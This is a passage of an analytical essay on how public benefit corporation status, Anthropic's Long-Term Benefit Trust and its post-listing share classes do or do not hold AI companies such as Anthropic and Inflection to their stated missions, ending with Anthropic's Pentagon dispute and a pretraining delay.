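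In July 2026, Inflection AI (2026) still called itself a public benefit corporation, with White as chief executive. Its mission statement repeated the part of the 2023 purpose about well-being and productivity and left out the parts about individual freedoms, the common good and future generations. The company may only have shortened the purpose for a press release, since it can't change its charter by issuing one.

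The same release announced an updated version of Pi and Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or switching careers. Inflection has therefore returned, at least in part, to building personal AI for consumers, the work most of its original team went to Microsoft to do.

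## What holds Anthropic to its public benefit purpose?

Anthropic has the same legal status that Inflection kept when its staff left, and Delaware's default rule for giving up that status is looser than the Nevada rule that applied to xAI. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic has special shares that determine who sits on its board and the outcome of shareholder votes. These shares do more than the statute to hold the company to its purpose, but they leave a great deal up to seven founders.

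### The purpose in the charter

Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed it to developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, looked through the charters that Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch had obtained from Delaware, and found that every later version up to 2024 used a new wording. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing, gives the current purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

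The word "long-term" gives directors a better reason to accept a loss now for a later benefit. Neither version mentions safety, though, and both commit the company to building advanced AI. A director who wants to release a powerful model quickly can cite the purpose about as easily as one who wants to hold it back, and they would argue over what "responsibly" means.

### What Anthropic added to the legal form

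PBC status allows directors to put the public ahead of profit, but it leaves the choice of directors to shareholders. Anthropic tried to fix this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), John Morley and his co-authors, who advised the company, describe PBC status as the first step and the Trust as the main innovation.

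The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the original plan, they elected one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. They also received advance notice of certain major decisions. The Trust is a "purpose trust", meaning the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people.

The case for this design is fairly strong. A director chosen by people who own no shares has less reason to favor shareholders when the balancing duty leaves the choice open. But the design works only if the trustees choose directors who care about the public benefit purpose, and if nobody can easily remove the trustees.

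### Who controls Anthropic since the listing

Anthropic now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
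| F (one share) | The co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The seven members of the founders' company are Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela (president), Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. A majority decides how to vote the Class F share. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four members can therefore control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the way the Class A votes split.

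New share sales don't dilute the Class F share, and the founders keep it even if they give away their other shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

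Outside investors have very little say. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. Both companies hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote.

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, so the founders can choose those directors by themselves. The Trust elects the other four, but Zinner notes that one of the four needs an additional approval. If the founders can withhold that approval, the Trust can freely choose only three directors, and neither side can fill a majority of the board alone.

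An empty seat can also weaken the Trust's control of the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October 2026. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and one whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so his side would have won an even split.

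The Trust's power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that, according to the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees can give advice and replace directors, but unlike the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, they can't stop the release of a model.

### What it would take to drop the status

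xAI's exit makes this the most important question about the new shares. The summary of voting rights at the front of Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the vote needed to end PBC status. The answer here therefore assumes Delaware's default rule, and a clause in the charter could make leaving harder.

That rule requires a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting power. With 50.1%, the founders can win or block the shareholder vote even if everyone else opposes them, so other investors could not end the commitment without them.

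The Trust probably could not, as a shareholder, veto a decision to drop PBC status. Its share carries no vote on general matters, and the change would leave its right to elect directors intact, so it would have no claim to a separate class vote.

The need for a board resolution protects Anthropic's public benefit purpose. With all seven seats filled and every director voting, the three directors whom the founders can choose would need one more vote to pass a resolution, and only a director elected by the Trust could provide it. The Trust could remove a director who seemed likely to agree. The weak point is the seat that needs an additional approval, because a director acceptable to the founders might side with them.

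By default, the founders can block an exit alone, but they need at least one Trust-elected director to approve one. That is better protection than an ordinary Delaware PBC has when its founder controls both the votes and the board, but weaker than Nevada's rule would have been. Nevada requires approval from two-thirds of every class of stock, so the Trust, as the only holder of Class T, could have vetoed an exit with its single share, and Amazon and Google would have had a vote too.

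Anthropic could not leave as quietly as xAI did, since a listed company has to disclose a change to its charter.

Once the founders leave and the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders will decide general votes. They could then approve an exit from benefit corporation status by a simple majority, and the Trust's directors would be the main obstacle.

The founder share also makes PBC status less important for one of its best uses, turning down a takeover. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had distrusted him. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. Anthropic's founders can already vote down a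 buyer they dislike, so the status mainly gives the directors legal cover for refusing. It would give them similar cover for accepting if they could argue that the buyer would serve the public benefit purpose well.

### Suing the directors

Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, a national exchange, so Delaware's $2 million threshold for an enforcement suit should apply. At the offer price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares.

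Without the special rule for listed companies, the plaintiffs would need 2% of all shares. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into a charitable fund make up about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. On that basis, 2% is roughly 340 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the offer price.

A lawsuit would still be hard to win. If a fund claimed that the board released a model before it was safe, Delaware's lenient rules would probably protect the directors if they could produce the safety tests they had read. The directors could also argue that revenue from the model pays for safety research, and that developing advanced AI is part of the purpose stated in the charter.

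The fund would also struggle to find a standard to hold the board to. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Even a successful plaintiff would be unlikely to get damages and could not vote the directors out. The best realistic result is probably a court order, plus any embarrassing documents disclosed during the case.

### Who can remove the Trust

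*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, examines companies that let a mission guardian override investors. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic is one of only three for-profit structures that have ever had such a guardian, and the other two have already gone badly wrong. Fried and Reiter point out that Anthropic's structure has a "kill switch" that could let a large enough majority of investors remove the Trust.

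Even if investors never use their power to dismiss the trustees, trustees who know about it have a reason to avoid any decision that would cost investors a lot of money, which are the decisions Anthropic created the Trust for.

The older documents contained good evidence of such a power. Anthropic had described "failsafe" provisions that let shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that the charter set a special voting threshold for changing the Trust's powers. By October 2026 the charter no longer had a clause that let other shareholders override the Trust, according to loops, who presumed that the mechanism was instead in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

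Fried and Reiter wrote before the founder share existed, and that share changes who could remove the Trust. Outside investors can't reach even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders, and several of the largest investors hold shares with no general vote. If removal depends on general voting power, investors can no longer remove the Trust by themselves. They might still be able to if votes are counted differently under the trust agreement.

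The founders may have gained the power that investors lost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This fits Business Standard's earlier report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that Anthropic planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

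Fried and Reiter's central worry therefore still applies, because the Trust seems to depend on people who could remove it. Those people are now insiders, who probably care more about the mission than the average investor does, but they also have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and a founder who gives away 80% would still have about $4 billion. Employees might not side with the Trust either. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff backed him against it.

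### Whether the Trust would stand up to the company

Mowshowitz has a further doubt, which is that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership supports him. The four trustees at the time of the filing were

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative,
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank,
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and
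- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

A fifth seat was empty. None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety, which the prospectus lists first among the expertise trustees should have. They are accomplished people, though, and choosing directors takes general good judgment more than technical knowledge. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors, so only they can routinely correct any gap in the group.

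The special shares also don't protect Anthropic against pressure from people who aren't acting as shareholders. According to Zinner, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due within twelve months of September 30, 2026. Some suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that this doesn't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company. Still, a company with bills that large can't pause its sales for long, regardless of who elects its board.

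### Two costly decisions

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Two of Anthropic's decisions give some early evidence.

The first is its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had earlier found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

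Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Anthropic's PBC status "arguably" came to the fore in this dispute. This reporter's cautious reading doesn't establish that the directors relied on the balancing duty, since an ordinary company could have refused the same terms to protect its reputation or keep its staff.

The second decision came ten days after the share sale closed. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as ruling out slowing down unless other companies did too, so Anthropic went somewhat further than he expected. The practical effect may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting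 to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the pause would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Security and alignment fit the charter's purpose well, but they also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, since it doesn't want its model to be stolen or to misbehave. Crediting the balancing duty would require evidence that the directors would have decided differently without it, such as board minutes, which companies rarely publish. Amodei also runs the company and shares control of the Class F share, so the delay is better evidence that he is willing to make sacrifices than that the Trust can force him to.
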